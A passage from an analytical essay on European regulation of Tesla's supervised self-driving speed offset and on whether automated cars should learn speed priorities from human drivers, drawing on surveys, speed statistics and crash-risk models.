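A speed offset lets the driver set the system's maximum speed a chosen percentage above the detected limit. Until November 2026 the highest setting was 50 percent, so on a street with a limit of 50 km/h the maximum could be 75 km/h. The car may drive that fast, but it still adapts its speed to the situation.

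A contextual speed setting adapts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings, including the speed of other traffic. Traficom describes it as a function for when the speed limit detected by the car is uncertain or inaccurate. Tesla's request is broader because it includes driving at an appropriate speed for the traffic even when this exceeds the detected limit.

The two descriptions imply different rule hierarchies. A car that uses other cars' speed only to estimate a limit it can't read may still put the speed limit first. If it has identified the limit as 50 but drives at 60 because everyone else does, it ranks matching traffic above the law. The speed offset doesn't involve copying, since it gives an individual owner the order of priorities she asks for, much as Templeton recommends.

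Traficom reports two reasons for the offset. The car may misread a limit and go too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt traffic that doesn't. A percentage is a crude remedy for misreading, because it raises the speed whether the car reads the limit too low or too high. If the car reads 50 where the limit is 80, an offset of 50 percent brings it up to 75, which helps. If it reads 50 where the limit is 30, the same offset still allows 75.

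The second kind of error does happen. The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove FSD for about 400 km over three days in July 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. It often displayed a limit of 50 even after showing on screen that it had recognized the 30 sign. The Czech report *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, published by Auto.cz, says the testers had used neither the offset nor the contextual setting. A car can therefore rank the speed limit above travel time and still speed because it has the limit wrong.

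Traficom treats widespread speeding as a risk, while defenders of copying cite it as support for their position. Jukka Juhola, a specialist at the agency, said that speeding is very common in Finland, so it may become very common with this system too, and that the authorities had to assess the consequences.

### From the Dutch approval to the German compromise

The Netherlands approved FSD on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority and data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system on Dutch roads, without relevant incidents according to RDW. That is reassuring about frequent failures but not about fatal crashes, because human drivers also usually cover that distance without one.

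Reuters alleged that Tesla had overstated safety data in its application. The Dutch regulator, RDW, denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had also done independent research, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*.

The approval was provisional and at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognize it without waiting for an EU-wide decision. Several did, reasoning that the driver remains responsible. A Reuters report in TimesLIVE quotes an Estonian official who gave this reason for approval despite remaining concerns about speeding. Denmark's road authority also said that obeying the limit is the driver's job.

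This answer settles who pays the fine but not which order of priorities the car should have, because the manufacturer still decides how easily a driver can make the car exceed the limit.

The Swedish Transport Administration rejected it. In an April 30 letter to the EU committee that handles such approvals, the administration argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the function. Reuters obtained the letter through a freedom of information request. Sweden is represented on the committee by a separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, which was still working out the country's position in June.

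The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected on legal grounds on September 29. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asked the European Commission and member states to reject the two speed functions, though not FSD as a whole. ETSC relies on paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of Regulation 171, which, as Auto.cz reports it, bars systems from letting the driver set a default offset that takes the maximum speed above the limit. ETSC also says the exemption under Article 39 never covered the speed offset.

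Tesla's list of requests gives this reading some support. The fifth request describes the contextual setting, and none of the five mentions an offset that the driver chooses. But Traficom compares the offset to ordinary cruise control, which also lets a driver exceed the limit.

ETSC was more careful about the contextual setting and didn't claim that it clearly breaches Regulation 171. It accepts that a car may use road layout, signs and infrastructure to work out the limit, but objects to using the speed of other vehicles, because speeding drivers don't show what the law allows. In the terms used here, ETSC thinks a car shouldn't infer the legal rule from the descriptive norm.

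Germany looked for a compromise. On October 6 its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla would limit the offset to 10 percent, and he promised to support quick approval across the EU. Germany had also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving" as somewhat misleading, and on October 8 Tesla began calling the system Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites.

RDW then announced that it had assessed and approved changes to the system. According to a translation of the November 3 statement by the French site Tesla Mag (2026), the maximum offset fell from 50 to 10 percent, so a car on a 50 km/h street can now go up to 55 instead of 75. Each time the driver starts the car, the offset returns to zero and the other speed-related functions are off. RDW didn't specify those functions, so it's unclear whether they include the contextual setting.

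According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, a later update in November also requires drivers to scroll a control on the steering wheel to confirm a maximum speed higher than the one displayed. The speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red while the car is over the limit.

The reset may matter more than the cap. Before, a driver could choose an offset once and speed on every later trip without thinking about it. The reset removes the kind of passive choice Beshears and colleagues warn about. The car now starts each trip with the speed limit ranked first, and the driver has to decide to change it, though a driver who is late can still choose 10 percent every morning. The reset might also answer part of ETSC's legal objection, since an offset that disappears whenever the car starts is arguably not a default.

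Neither reason for the offset explains why the cap should be 10 percent. A car that misreads an 80 km/h limit as 50 gains only 5 km/h from the offset, and the margin needed to match traffic depends on the traffic's speed. The figure looks like the result of bargaining between a company that wanted flexibility and governments that wanted the law obeyed. So far the German position has prevailed over Sweden's demand to remove the function and over Tesla's original design. RDW's stated reason is that a small deviation may be necessary for safety and traffic flow, and that the driver remains responsible.

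### The vote on EU-wide approval

The compromise applies only where national authorities have accepted the Dutch approval. By late November it applied in 12 countries, including the Netherlands and, most recently, Italy. Approval for the whole EU requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population.

Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries have 28.6 percent of the EU's population. Adding Germany would raise that to 47.1 percent, and adding France as well would raise it to 62.4 percent, but supporters would still be one country short. With Germany but not France, they would need another 17.9 percent of the population from the other 13 countries, which together have 37.6 percent. Countries that recognized the Dutch approval don't have to vote for it, and Estonia said in June that it was undecided.

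Reports conflict on France's position. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* says France has refused to authorize the system as it stands, while Tesla Mag says the French government has not made its position public.

The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. Its draft agenda for December 15 lists the Dutch request "with possible vote." Marie Mannes of Reuters noted in *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting* that this was the first time the Commission had explicitly raised that possibility. On December 1, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote at that meeting as possible.

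If the member states reject the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it, according to Denmark's road authority. If they accept it, Traficom says, the Commission would have to adapt the general rules, and after about two years every manufacturer could use the technology the exemption covers. Since Tesla's fifth request was for the contextual setting, other companies' cars might then also be allowed to set their maximum speed based on the traffic around them.

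## Do people endorse the priorities they act on?

The regulators who objected to Tesla's rolling stops and speed offset had little evidence on whether drivers approve of driving that way. Anyone who wants a car to learn its priorities from people needs that evidence.

What drivers do differs from what they say is right, for several possible reasons. Drivers may misjudge what they gain by speeding, give in to temptation, sincerely put saving time first, or break rules that serve no purpose. Each reason would require a different machine design.

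### What drivers admit and what they condemn

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded by American motoring clubs, surveys US drivers every year about risky driving. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports answers from 2,699 members of a nationally representative panel who had driven in the previous 30 days, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

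| Behavior | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Think people important to them would disapprove | Did it in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% |
| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 90% | 37% |
| Running a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely | 78% | 95% | 28% |

The people who condemn a behavior may not be the ones who do it, so the table doesn't establish widespread hypocrisy. For speeding on freeways and on residential streets, the first and last columns add up to less than 100 percent in each case, so it's possible that nobody belongs to both groups. For red lights they add up to 106 percent, so at least 6 percent of drivers ran a light and also consider it very dangerous.

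The overlaps in the middle column are larger, but that column measures the perceived injunctive norm, which is what drivers think other people approve or disapprove of. A driver can know that her mother would disapprove and still disagree with her.

In an earlier edition of the index, 73 percent of drivers called running a red light completely unacceptable, and 36 percent admitted doing it in the previous month (Claims Journal, 2015). At least 9 percent of drivers, or a quarter of those who admitted running a light, had therefore done something they called completely unacceptable. The overlap was also at least 9 percent for driving 10 mph over the limit on residential streets, which 65 percent called completely unacceptable and 44 percent admitted doing. The true overlaps could be much larger.

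How often people break a rule matters too. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the drivers who had run a red light did so only once in the month, and fewer than 2 percent of all drivers did it regularly or fairly often. Someone who runs one light in a month has probably stopped at dozens of others. A program that counted every approach to a red light would infer that she ranks stopping at red lights above saving time.

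The survey has no question about drivers' own behavior at stop signs, but it has one about other drivers in their neighborhood. About 47 percent of respondents said those drivers always or almost always come to a complete stop, and 18 percent said they hardly ever or never do. The running example's figure of 80 percent of drivers rolling through stop signs is invented, and these impressions are too vague to confirm it or rule it out.

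The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) uses 78 automatic counters to measure speeding instead of asking drivers. The counters are placed away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras so that drivers can choose their speed. In 2024, 43 percent of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44 percent on motorways, but only 9 percent on single-carriageway roads with a 60 mph limit. In 2018, the shares were 51 percent on 30 mph roads and 50 percent on motorways. The department expects less speeding across the whole network than at these sites.

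Most cars therefore kept to the limit even where speeding was easy, but this depended on the time of day. On 30 mph roads, 42 percent of cars exceeded the limit during the day and 56 percent at night. A program that treated what most drivers do as their revealed priority would rank obeying the limit above saving time during the day and below it at night. Some daytime drivers may have kept to the limit only because they were stuck behind a slower car.

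### What people want from a car that drives for them

A driver's opinion of her own speeding is only indirect evidence of how she wants a machine to drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested how people want a machine to drive by using a simulator. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four simulated cars. One car repeated the student's own driving, and another repeated a different participant's. The researchers designed the other two to drive aggressively or defensively.

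The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jerky steering so that students wouldn't recognize their own driving. The students then rated how much they would want each driving style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each driving style was from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at intersections. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, but thought it was their own. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 percent misidentified their actual style. The correlation was 0.86 between preferred and believed style, but only 0.40 between believed and actual style.

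If this holds more widely, an owner who is asked whether her car should drive like her will say yes, but if the car copies her, it will drive more aggressively than she wants.

The study is small, and its main statistical test treats each student's four tasks as separate observations, which makes the result look firmer than it is. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, the students had driven more defensively than the style they later chose. They could choose from only four styles, and nobody asked whether the car should obey the speed limit.

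The students had changed roles as well as perspectives. Basu and colleagues mention earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. A student might fully endorse her own fast driving and still want a gentler ride when someone else drives. But the people in a self-driving car are passengers, so a designer has reason to follow their preferences as passengers anyway.

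*Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports a result more favorable to copying. It describes cars that copy nearby human drivers when those drivers all behave the same way, and people in its user study were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes such a car might make. The two findings are compatible, because a passenger may want her car to copy local drivers but not her own habits.

Direct evidence on whether automated cars should ever speed is weaker. In Robohub's 2014 reader poll, *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?*, 33 percent said that an automated car in a city should never exceed the limit, 21 percent would allow up to 5 km/h over, and 11 percent up to 20 km/h over. Another 18 percent thought such cars shouldn't have the same limits as human drivers. The respondents were readers of a robotics site who chose to take part, years before most people could ride in such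 a car. Even among them, more than half wanted the car to stay within 5 km/h of the limit.

### Mistakes about time and risk

Some drivers speed because they think it saves more time than it does. The psychologists Ola Svenson and Eyal Peer have studied this error, called the time-saving bias. People tend to overestimate the time they save by speeding up when they are already going fast, and underestimate it when they are going slowly.

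A trip of length d takes d/v at speed v, so going from v₁ to v₂ saves d/v₁ − d/v₂. Over 10 km, going from 50 to 60 km/h cuts the trip from 12 minutes to 10, saving 2 minutes. Going from 100 to 110 km/h cuts it from 6 minutes to about 5 minutes 27 seconds, saving 33 seconds, which is less than a third as much for the same 10 km/h increase.

A program that ignores this bias will misestimate how much drivers value time. Suppose a driver on a motorway accepts some extra risk because she thinks going 110 will save her 2 minutes, when it will actually save 33 seconds. If the program treats her as knowing the true figure, it will infer that she would take the same risk to save 33 seconds. Its estimate of the risk she will accept per minute saved will then be more than three and a half times the correct value.

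On fast roads, correcting the time-saving bias supports ranking the speed limit above saving time, but in town it undermines that ranking. If she thinks that going from 50 to 60 in town saves one minute when it actually saves two, and she speeds anyway, then she cares more about time than the program infers. Telling her the truth would give her a better reason to speed on the streets where most pedestrians are.

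Drivers also misjudge themselves. In the AAA survey, 78 percent considered themselves safer than other drivers and 1 percent less safe. Those who rated their skill more highly were more likely to report driving 15 mph over the freeway limit and running red lights. Overconfidence may lead people to take such risks, but speeding for years without a crash may also convince people that they are skilled.

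A third mistake is about what the speed limit is. In RAC's *Half of drivers break 30mph speed limits*, a statement on an earlier year's British figures, the motoring organization's head of policy suggested that drivers look for speed-limit signs, which are much less common on 30 mph roads. This could explain some of the speeding on those roads, but it can't easily explain the 44 percent on motorways, where the limit for cars is 70 mph nearly everywhere.

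If mistakes are the cause, the designer should model what drivers believe and infer what they would do with accurate beliefs. The program would need separate evidence of what drivers believe, because a record of speeds doesn't contain it.

### Temptation and speed limiters

A driver may know all the facts, plan to keep to the limit, and speed once she is late. THINK!, the British government's road-safety campaign, uses this idea in *Speed. Check it or regret it*, which is aimed at young men and attributes their speeding to overconfidence and to situational pressure, such as being in a rush, driving with friends or getting caught up in the moment. The American survey fits this to some extent. Nearly three quarters of those who had driven 15 mph over the freeway limit had done so only once or a few times in the month, which looks more like a lapse than a policy. However, a driver who speeds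 only when she is late may value time more on those days.

Speed limiters offer a better test, because a driver can choose one before the temptation to speed arises. The clearest figures on their effect come from trucks. British law requires heavy goods vehicles to have limiters set to 56 mph. The Department for Transport found that only 2 percent of articulated trucks exceeded their 60 mph limit on motorways, compared with 34 percent that exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads, where the limiter has no effect.

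A program that learned from trucks on motorways would conclude that their drivers put the law first, but on 30 mph roads it would find that about a third of them don't. The trucks keep to the law on motorways mainly because they have speed limiters. The drivers didn't choose the limiters, so their motorway speeds aren't evidence of whether they endorse putting the law first.

A limiter that drivers can override would be more informative. According to Jervis's *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*, the European Union and Northern Ireland have required speed assistance on new models since 2024, while Great Britain has not. Drivers can override the conventional systems, as Road Safety GB's *Police data reveals extreme speeding on 20mph and 30mph roads* explains, whereas an intervening system allows only limited, monitored overrides.

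The timing of overrides would matter more than their number. A driver who switches the system off in her driveway every morning has probably decided against it. If she leaves it on at home but overrides it ten minutes later when she is running late, she is like Alice at the donut store. Leaving it on is only weak evidence that she endorses it, since she may never have thought about the setting. Paying for an optional limiter is stronger evidence, especially if she keeps using it.

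Tesla's European cars now create a similar record. The speed offset resets to zero each time the driver starts the car, so the company can see who sets it again on each trip and whether they do so before leaving or after they fall behind.

Polls suggest that some drivers would welcome help keeping to the speed limit, but more want it for other people. In the AAA survey, 72 percent supported devices that stop drivers convicted of serious speeding offenses from exceeding the limit, while 59 percent supported a device in every new car that only warns the driver.

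A learner that attributes speeding to temptation should give more weight to the choices people make before a trip than to those they make during it, though it can't justify that weighting from the driving record alone.

### Drivers who mean it

Many people probably speed because they think saving a few minutes is worth a small risk. The British figures suggest that drivers who speed have a good deal of control over it. On 30 mph roads, 43 percent of cars exceeded the limit, but only 4 percent exceeded it by more than 10 mph. On motorways, the shares were 44 and 7 percent. Drivers who had lost their self-control would probably be more erratic.

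These figures don't fit an order that ranks time above everything else. Drivers could be weighing the law against time, as in a weighted sum. They could also rank safety above time and time above the law, and consider 36 mph safe but 45 mph dangerous. Either way, a car that learned only that time ranks above the speed limit would have missed why these drivers don't go faster.

Drivers also give reasons for speeding other than saving time. In an RAC survey included in the department's release, motorists who admitted speeding chose up to three reasons. On motorways, the most common reason, chosen by 39 percent, was that they drive at the speed of other road users. These drivers may care more about keeping up with traffic than about arriving early. If so, a car alone on the road at night would have no reason to copy their speed.

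In 2004 the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone compared the travel time saved with the lives lost when US states raised their speed limits. If a state knew the consequences and raised its limit anyway, it valued one life at no more than the travel time saved per death.

Templeton guesses, for example, that faster self-driving cars would save 36 years of waking time and cause 0.2 extra deaths. That is 180 years saved per death, so a state that accepted this exchange would be treating 180 years of people's travel time as worth at least one life.

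The ratio would show what a state accepted, but a driver makes a different choice. She counts all the time she saves but only part of the risk, since some of it falls on others, whereas a legislature is supposed to count both in full. She also decides about one trip, while a higher limit changes the speed of thousands of cars. Legislators decide in advance and have to defend their votes, so their choice is in some ways closer to an endorsed priority than a driver's, although they may be responding to voters who want fewer tickets or may not foresee how many people will die.

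Public opinion on speed limits is divided by age. In a survey reported in *Older drivers are likely to reject 80mph motorway speed proposal* (Salisbury, 2026), 64 percent of people over 65 wanted to keep the British motorway limit at 70 mph. Some of them may drive at 75 themselves, like Sagoff's speeder who votes for enforcement.

When people endorse the priorities they act on, correcting those priorities would replace their judgment with the designer's. The learner should copy the trade-off they make, including the points where they stop trading one priority for another, as long as the choice affects only them, which is usually not true of speeding.

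### Limits that serve no purpose

Drivers may also respect the law in general but break a particular rule because they think it is a bad one. In the RAC's survey, 52 percent of drivers who admitted exceeding a 20 mph limit chose as a reason that the limit was inappropriate for the road, making it the most common reason. At the 20 mph sites in England where the Department for Transport has data, 76 percent of cars exceeded the limit. The department warns that these sites are mostly through roads and don't represent quiet residential streets, so they may be the places where 20 mph seems too slow.

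Someone who says that a speed limit serves no purpose is making a factual claim, which we can check against casualty figures. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit on most of its 30 mph roads to 20 mph. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports that between April to June 2023 and the same months of 2026, casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads combined fell from 584 to 378, and collisions fell from 477 to 299.

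The new limit may have caused much of that fall, but probably not all of it. According to the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, casualties fell by 20 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, both on 20 and 30 mph roads and on all Welsh roads together, so they must have fallen about as fast on roads with higher limits. Working back from 378 shows that nearly half of the three-year fall came in that last year, when something other than the new default was probably reducing casualties everywhere. Lee Waters, the former minister who introduced the policy, said that people should compare these figures with trends on roads where the limit hadn't changed.

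The evidence tends to count against drivers who think the 20 mph limit is pointless, but it doesn't show that the limit makes sense on every street. A through road with no houses might be safe at 30 mph even if the policy has saved lives elsewhere.

This explanation works better for a stop sign at an empty intersection with a clear view, where a full stop may protect nobody, than for a red light. The AAA asked about a light that had just turned red when the driver could have stopped safely, and cross traffic may be about to move at that moment.

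If drivers break the law because the rules are bad, a program that learns from their driving shouldn't conclude that they rank time above the law. They may put the law first wherever it serves a purpose. The program should check whether violations cluster at particular signs and report those signs to the highway authority. The car could keep stopping at them in the meantime.

### Answers that make drivers look good

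All these explanations assume that drivers mean what they say. But people tend to give survey answers that make them look good, a problem known as social desirability bias. Zhang and Steinbach warn that respondents may under-report behavior that others see as undesirable. Respondents may also exaggerate their disapproval of it. Under-reporting makes the gap between words and conduct look smaller than it is, while exaggerated disapproval makes it look larger, so the net effect is hard to predict.

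A survey by IAM RoadSmart, a British road-safety charity, shows how hard it is to check such answers. Of 2,053 motorists, 61 percent admitted breaking a 30 mph limit in the past year. If every driver had the same 43 percent chance of speeding each time she passed one of the government's counters, fewer than 1 in 250 would pass ten without speeding. So either a large minority of drivers almost never speed while others do so habitually, or many of the 39 percent who didn't admit speeding had forgotten or weren't being honest. The counters can't show which, because they don't follow individual drivers.

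Vague questions make it easier for drivers to condemn speeding without condemning themselves. Business Motoring's *Summer months see speeding spike as police find drivers doubling limit* reports RAC research in which 86 percent of drivers supported measures against "excessive" speeding. A driver who does 36 in a 30 mph zone can support such measures without considering their own speed excessive.

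Support falls when the question is specific. In the AAA survey, 61 percent considered driving 10 mph over the limit on residential streets very or extremely dangerous, but only 47 percent supported cameras that would ticket drivers for exceeding that margin. Support for the cameras was almost the same a year earlier, at 46 percent, according to AAA's *Traffic Safety* (2025). So at least 14 percent of drivers consider the behavior dangerous but don't support the cameras. Some may object to cameras because of privacy or cost. Others may not want a ticket, which suggests that they disapprove of speeding less strongly than their answers imply.

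Researchers can reduce the pressure to look good by letting people hide their individual answers. In a randomized response survey, each person privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If a share y of the answers is yes, the share of people whose truthful answer is yes is 2y − 1. Suppose 27 percent of drivers say openly that running a red light is sometimes acceptable, and 70 percent answer yes in the coin-flip version. The true share would be about 40 percent, so about 13 percent of drivers would have hidden their opinion when asked openly.

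If people state their priorities mostly to make a good impression, a designer who corrects a car toward those priorities would be building in a priority order that people neither follow nor want. The students in Basu's study had less reason to try to impress anyone, because they rated rides without knowing which driving was their own.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A study that followed the same drivers over time could separate the explanations better than another survey. Researchers could recruit several hundred people and record their speeds for a month, long enough for them to forget about the recorder. They could then randomly assign the drivers to three groups. The first would get accurate figures for how much time their own speeding had saved and how much risk it had added. The second would get a speed limiter that they could set before leaving and override on the road. The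 third would get neither, to show how speeds change without either one.

| Main reason for speeding | Response to accurate figures | Response to the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about time or risk | Speeds change, mostly downward on fast roads | Little interest in it |
| Temptation | Little change | They set it, sometimes override it, and set it again the next day |
| Real preference | Little change | They leave it off |
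| Bad limits | Change only on roads where the figures show a danger | They override it on the same few roads as other drivers |

Afterward, all the participants could decide whether a self-driving car taking them on an actual hour-long trip may exceed the speed limit, by how much and for what reason. They would have to ride under the rules they chose, so they would have less reason to choose whatever sounds responsible. The researchers could ask again a month later to see whether the participants would still choose the same rules.

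Many drivers would probably fit more than one row. The same woman might overestimate how much time speeding saves her on the motorway, lose patience near home, and be right that the sign at the end of her street is pointless. A program would have to correct her estimate in the first case, hold her to her own plan in the second, and look into the sign in the third, even though a traffic counter would record all three as speeding.

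## Who bears the risk, and what copying does to the norm

Drivers' speeds could be a bad guide for machines even if every driver endorsed her own speeding and knew exactly how much time it saved and how much danger it added. Other people bear part of that danger, and a large fleet that copies the traffic around it also becomes part of that traffic.

### How danger grows with average speed

A faster car needs more distance to stop and has more energy in a collision, as ETSC's *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (2019) explains. Researchers often describe the combined effect with the power model, for which Göran Nilsson proposed exponents in 2004. If the mean speed on a road changes from V₀ to V₁, the model multiplies the number of fatal crashes by (V₁/V₀)⁴. A 10 percent rise in mean speed therefore increases fatal crashes by about 46 percent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

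*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) re-estimated the exponents from studies published after 2000 and found a stronger effect.

| Outcome | Exponent | Effect of 10 percent higher mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes (Nilsson) | 4 | +46% |
| Fatal and serious crashes (Nilsson) | 3 | +33% |
| All injury crashes (Nilsson) | 2 | +21% |
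| Deaths (Elvik and colleagues) | 5.5 | +69% |
| All injury crashes (Elvik and colleagues) | 3.9 | +45% |

The newer exponents come from only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. Elvik and colleagues prefer the exponents calculated without the roads with the highest starting speeds, where the data implied that slowing from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an earlier analysis of 526 estimates from 115 studies, found smaller effects in urban areas than in rural ones. Another formula, which multiplies deaths by e^(0.08 × the change in km/h), fits the recent data about as well as the power model. For a rise from 50 to 55 km/h, it gives a 49 percent increase in deaths, compared with 69 percent from the power model.

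The power model uses the average speed of all traffic. If one driver in 1,000 goes 10 percent faster, the average rises by 0.01 percent, and the model predicts about 0.04 percent more fatal crashes on that road. If all 1,000 do, it predicts 46 percent more. Human drivers rarely change their speed together, but a manufacturer could change the speed of every car it has sold with one software update.

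A driver who speeds also endangers herself. Elvik and colleagues reanalyzed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars that crashed with the speeds of other cars. They found that an individual driver's risk rises with her speed in much the same way, perhaps slightly less steeply. They accept the criticism that these studies didn't control for the kind of people who drive fast.

People outside a car have less protection than those inside it. In a 2017 study of speeding, the US National Transportation Safety Board cites an estimate that a pedestrian hit by a car has a 25 percent risk of severe injury at 23 mph, 50 percent at 31 mph and 75 percent at 39 mph. In 2014, 360 pedestrians and cyclists died in speeding-related crashes in the United States. About 7,300 people died in speeding-related crashes involving passenger vehicles, so most of the victims were inside vehicles. Many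 of them may have chosen the speed, but passengers and people in other cars did not.

This division of the risk can cause errors in a program that infers priorities from driving speeds. Suppose speeding on a trip saves time that a driver values at 3 points and adds 4 points of expected harm, half of it to her and half to strangers. If she thinks only of herself, she weighs the 3 points of time against her 2 points of harm and speeds. A program built on the assumption that she bears all 4 points will underestimate how much she cares about her own safety.

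A program that accounts for her facing only 2 points of danger can infer her own trade-off correctly, but a car that simply applies it will ignore the danger to strangers, just as she did. The designer could instead use her values without copying her choice, by taking the rate at which she trades time against danger to herself and making the car count everyone's danger at that rate. The car would then compare 3 with 4 and keep to the limit.

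### The car people would buy

The interests of a car's occupants conflict most sharply with everyone else's when a crash is unavoidable and the car can only affect who dies. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about such cases in six online surveys.

In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how a car should be programmed, from 0 for protecting the passenger at all costs to 100 for minimizing deaths, and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on the number of lives saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

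People were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice both of them to minimize deaths and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

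Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose each car has the same small chance p per year of having to choose between its one passenger and ten pedestrians, and everyone walks as much as they ride. If all cars minimize deaths, each person has a yearly risk p of dying as a passenger in such a case. If only one person switches to a car that protects its passenger, her own risk falls to zero and other people's combined risk rises by 10p. If everyone switches, each person's risk is 10p.

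A company that learned its priorities from sales would therefore build protective cars, even if most of its customers thought such cars were wrong and would be safer if nobody could buy one. Correcting for buyers' mistakes wouldn't help, because each buyer is right about what protects her. Sagoff's speeders are in the same position. Driving records have a similar flaw, because they contain only drivers' choices.

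The choices people make at the wheel may still differ from those they would want in a car they bought. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people in a virtual car choose whom to hit, and they generally spared as many virtual people as possible. A program that learned from these choices would infer an order closer to the one Bonnefon's respondents called moral. But nobody can die in a simulator, so the drivers had less reason to protect themselves.

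The surveys also complicate the case for setting the order in public. The fifth asked 376 people whether the law should enforce such sacrifices. Average agreement was highest when the car's software would save ten people, but even then it was only about 40 out of 100. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. A quick vote might therefore have produced the buyers' order, though the respondents hadn't deliberated.

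Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying safer cars. A rough calculation supports this. If automated cars would prevent half of all traffic deaths, and the rule about sacrifice would prevent one death in a thousand, then a year's delay would cause as many deaths as the rule would prevent in 500 years. The calculation assumes that people would refuse to buy cars that follow the rule. The respondents earned 25 cents each for answering questions about cars that hardly anyone could buy in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that such early opinions might not last. Since nobody bought anything, the surveys compare two kinds of stated priority and don't establish a revealed one.

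### What survives if the dilemmas are unrealistic

A common objection to these dilemmas is that they almost never happen. A car that sees ten people in time to swerve can usually brake, and it can't know that either choice will kill someone. Bonnefon and colleagues concede that the scenarios are unlikely and that they leave out uncertainty, but reply that a car's software still needs some rule for them, and that rare cases will occur once there are millions of cars. The software does need some rule, but general ones about braking and avoiding people may be enough, without one that compares one passenger with ten pedestrians. The objection is a good reason not to treat the 76 percent as a specification.

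The conflict of interest remains because it also arises in ordinary driving. Braking hard for a pedestrian who might step out makes her safer but raises the risk that a collision from behind will injure the passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car can avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, and its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the rider is to survive being hit. If hitting the motorcycle gives the rider a 1 in 5 chance of dying and swerving gives the passenger a 1 in 100 chance, a car whose rules rank its passenger's safety above everyone else's will hit the motorcycle, while one whose rules treat all lives alike will swerve.

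Speeding is a milder case than either, because driving faster also endangers the people in the car. A passenger who wants to be safe will choose a lower speed than one who only wants to be early, which also benefits pedestrians. But she has no selfish reason to slow down as much as the pedestrians would like.

### Speed limits copied from drivers

American highway engineers were basing speed limits on how people drive long before anyone programmed a car to copy human drivers. Since as early as the 1940s, they have used the 85th-percentile speed, which 85 percent of drivers don't exceed when traffic is flowing freely, to set limits on stretches of road where the general legal limit doesn't fit. This turns a descriptive norm, how fast most people drive, into law. Until 2023, the national manual on signs and signals advised setting the limit within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed.

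Its rationale resembles the argument that drivers know things nobody has written down. According to the NTSB, the practice assumes that most drivers can judge a suitable speed from the weather, traffic and road, and that they drive at reasonable speeds. Research from the late 1950s supported it by finding that drivers who went much faster or slower than most were in a disproportionate number of crashes. Another reason is fairness: in an example in *Determining the 85th Percentile Speed*, part of the Texas transportation department's manual, a limit 7 mph below the 85th percentile would "unfairly penalize" another 25 percent of drivers, whose speed the department considers reasonable.

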